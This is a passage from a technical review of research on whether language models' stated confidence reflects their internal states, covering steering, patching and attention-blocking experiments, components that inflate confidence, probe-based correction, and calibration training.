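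In factual recall, a model seems to have a little information about its own errors that an outsider lacks, and training could teach it to use that information. But a scoring-rule reward gives little incentive to do so, because features an outsider can see, such as the topic and apparent difficulty, predict errors about as well on most questions. A developer could strengthen the incentive by training on questions that similar models answer differently, where those features help least.

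## Whether the stated number comes from the model's internal state

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information about its errors, but not that the model uses this information when it states a confidence. To test that, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and check whether the stated confidence changes.

Kumaran and colleagues did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model first answered trivia questions. A new prompt then showed it each question and the answer it had given, followed by a line break and a request for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model had to give its rating right after it, without reasoning first. These ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

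A language model computes the state at each token from that token and the ones before it, so the state at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating. If the model computes its confidence only after that request, changing the state at the line break should have little effect on the rating.

### Steering, patching and swapping

To steer a model, researchers add a fixed vector to its hidden state. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the states from 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and from 25 that it had rated "No chance", and took the difference:

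$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}, \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

All fifty answers were correct, so $v$ isn't simply the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding $v$ at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This order suggests that information about confidence forms right after the answer and reaches the colon later.

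Patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the input no longer identified the answer. High ratings fell to the lowest class. They then used patching to restore the original state at one token and one layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none (−1.4%). For example, if a rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.24.

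Kumaran and colleagues expected only a partial recovery because the damaged answer still affected every other token. But the result is also consistent with information reaching the rating by other routes.

Restoring a state might bring back the content of the answer instead of a level of confidence. To separate the two, Kumaran and colleagues swapped states between questions. When a question with a high confidence rating received the line-break state of a question with a low one, its rating fell, and the opposite swap raised the low rating. These shifts were larger than the changes from swaps between questions with similar ratings. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, and each swap paired questions of similar length.

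### Blocking the route to the rating

When a model processes a token, it uses attention to draw on the states of earlier tokens. Researchers can block a particular connection by setting its attention weight to zero. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a shorter prompt that called for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the connection from the final colon to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking the colon's connections to the question and the answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. The model therefore doesn't seem to process the answer again when it writes the rating.

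With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's direct connection to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could pass through the hundred or more tokens in between. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% changed, so the line break evidently carries much of the information but not all of it.

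Kumaran and colleagues found the same general pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, though steering had weaker effects. They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the line break also worked in this model, but replacing the state there with an average had no effect. The written reasoning before the answer apparently contained the same information, so the model did not need the state at the line break.

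### What the early estimate contains

The simplest source for this estimate would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of these probabilities, including the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening on the state just before the answer, from which the model generates the answer's first token, didn't change the rating. They conclude that the rating reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

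However, the 38% comes from layer 40, well after the layers where changes at the line break had the most effect, so the rating may not use all of that information. Despite the additional information, the rating was slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The swaps also do not show that the model has privileged knowledge. Questions with high ratings are probably about better-known subjects. If the line-break state encodes how well known a subject is, swapping it would change the rating in the way Kumaran and colleagues observed. The stated confidence would then come from the model's internal state, but an outside observer could make the same judgement from the question alone.

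### Components that push the number up

A good internal estimate could still be distorted before the model writes it down. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 99. Just before each model wrote its number, they compared the average logit of high numbers (70 to 99) with that of low numbers (0 to 30).

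They then replaced the model's wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the preference for high numbers. They used an attribution method to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The components with the largest effects were mostly in the middle and late layers. In each model, seven or eight of the ten highest-ranked components were the same on all three sets of questions.

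Zhao and colleagues also tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer by substituting other answers for the model's own. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table gives each kind of substitute, with examples for this question and the average effect over the selected cases.

| Substituted answer | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
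|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.5 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.7 |

Every substitution lowered the model's confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in the model's own answer, largely regardless of whether it is true.

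But they had selected cases in which the right answer lowered confidence, which made such a result more likely. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, the top ten components were completely different. The same model may therefore contain other components that do respond to correctness.

To reduce overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues steered the ten highest-ranked components away from the direction associated with high confidence. They compared the results with Platt scaling, which they fitted on half of the stated confidences and tested on the other half. All values in the table are ECE.

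| Model and questions | No correction | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Steering greatly reduced the error, which supports the claim that these components inflate the stated number. Platt scaling reduced it further in all four cases, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim a better calibration method. They report no AUROC, but the Brier score suggests that steering mostly lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike. Qwen answered about 20% of the NQOpen questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.2 would have given a Brier score of about 0.16, the same as the best steering.

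The components that inflate the stated number act at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma retrieves its earlier estimate. A model could therefore form an informative estimate after answering and then raise it as it writes the number. But the two groups worked mainly with different models, and neither traced the estimate through these components.

### Steering the number towards a probe's estimate

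Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have a good estimate of their accuracy but fail to express it. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, mainly without post-training. In one prompt they asked the model to solve a problem, and in another they asked only how confident it was that it could. A linear probe on the model's internal states at the end of the first prompt predicted how often the model would be right in 50 attempts. For Qwen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy.

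A second probe predicted the stated confidence from the states at the end of the other prompt. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. But the two estimates could still be correlated, because the features the probes use may rise and fall together.

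Miao and Ungar also tried a prompt that asked for both a confidence and a solution. Under this prompt, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, the prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the model's internal states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect therefore seems to come from the combined request, not from the reasoning itself.

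Their correction sets a target confidence for each question by adjusting the accuracy probe's output with isotonic regression. On separate questions, they measure how much each steering strength changes the average stated confidence. They then choose the strength that should bring the model's stated confidence to the target. The table shows the ECE on MATH, calculated from the average of 50 stated confidences per question and the model's success rate on that question.

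| Model | Stated confidence | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar report a reduction of four to seven times, which doesn't match the range in their own results.

The calibration comes from the probe, which Miao and Ungar trained on the model's measured accuracy. A developer could show users the probe's target directly, without steering the model to write it. They don't report how well calibrated the targets were, so it is unclear whether steering preserved all of the probe's accuracy.

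The experiment does show that a direction in the hidden states controls the stated number, even after post-training. When Miao and Ungar took the direction from the original Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to the post-trained version, average stated confidence fell from 88% to 39% with strong negative steering and rose to 99% with strong positive steering. But this control doesn't mean that the model normally sets the number from its accuracy estimate. Gemma also rated an answer already in the prompt, whereas these models had no answer to evaluate because they rated their ability to solve a problem before attempting it.

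### Confidence in the wording

Users also judge a model's confidence by how firmly it writes. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scores each step in a long chain of reasoning by how closely the decisiveness of its wording matches the model's internal confidence. *MetaFaith* scores claims in the same way.

Another language model rates the decisiveness. The internal confidence is harder to estimate. For shorter answers, researchers usually measure how consistent repeated responses are. But two chains of reasoning may reach the same answer through different steps, so the steps can't be compared one to one. Gani and colleagues therefore keep everything before a step fixed, sample ten continuations, and count how many agree with the original step.

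They estimate internal confidence in two other ways. One combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries some confidence over from earlier steps. The other measures how concentrated the model's probability is on a few tokens at each point. The table shows average values for two reasoning models on AIME (a mathematics competition) and HLE (a set of expert questions).

| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Confidence from hidden states | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from sampling |
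|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

On AIME, DeepSeek's wording was on average too decisive by two estimates of its internal confidence and too hesitant by the third. QwQ's wording was too hesitant by every estimate, yet it answered only 11% of the HLE questions correctly. More confident wording would have matched QwQ's internal confidence better, but it would have been more misleading about its chance of being right.

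The scores also depend on arbitrary choices. The estimate from token probabilities has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A different divisor would change the faithfulness score even if the model stayed the same. A high score also doesn't prove that the wording follows internal confidence. If a model's internal confidence always lies between 0.6 and 0.8, wording with a constant decisiveness of 0.7 scores at least 0.9 on every step.

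Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on written reasoning. This training didn't by itself make the models' wording more faithful. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express their confidence faithfully mostly didn't work on reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues had found that reasoning models generally state better-calibrated confidence, so a model's final number can be better calibrated without the wording before it being more faithful.

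### Acting on the stated confidence

If a stated number reflects the model's own certainty, the model's decisions should usually agree with it. In Kumaran's study, where models could commit to an answer or opt out, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would give its answer to a user than of whether the answer was right. This suggests that the number is connected to the model's behaviour even when it poorly predicts accuracy.

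Stated confidence doesn't reliably predict decisions in every model. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often stated at least 90% confidence and then declined to answer under a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile. Even when confidence and decisions correlate, one may not cause the other, since a question that looks hard could separately lower the stated number and make the model decline. Researchers can test for a causal link by steering the model's internal confidence and checking whether its decision changes. Kumaran and colleagues cite a companion paper, *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behavior* (2026), which applied steering to abstention.

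### What calibration training changes inside the model

The researchers in these causal experiments did not train the models for calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* examines a model before and after calibration training with the same reward as RLCR.

Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Always stating a confidence of 0.358 would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, not just to state lower numbers.

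The researchers used a logit lens to find where in the model this change happened. This method converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. Before training, the late layers gave higher probability to high confidence numbers for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they shifted towards low numbers for many wrong answers and more moderate numbers for right ones.

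The researchers also checked whether responses with similar hidden states at the confidence token before training still had similar states afterwards. These similarities hardly changed in any layer. When they instead trained a model to insert a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning, the late layers changed much more. They conclude that training a model to state its confidence mainly sharpened the connection between an existing signal and the output.

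This is plausible, but neither comparison shows whether the existing signal represents the model's certainty in its answer or the apparent difficulty of the question. Overall similarity can also stay high when training changes only a few directions, and those might be the ones that determine confidence. Training also affected more than the stated number. Per token, the probabilities of the confidence digits changed especially strongly, but most of the total change was in the reasoning, which contains far more tokens.

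The paper also includes a patching experiment on hidden states, but the researchers call its results suggestive because they changed the state at only one token. They didn't use steering or attention blocking to trace where the trained model's number comes from. Damani et al. and Bani-Harouni et al. evaluated the calibration of their reward-trained models but didn't intervene on the hidden states behind the stated confidence.

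A more direct test would be to repeat Kumaran and colleagues' swaps before and after training with a scoring rule. Researchers could swap states between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which would rule out question difficulty as an explanation. If the stated confidence followed the swapped state more closely after training, the model would have learned to use information about the particular answer. Researchers would still need an outside predictor, given the same question and answers, to establish whether that information was privileged.
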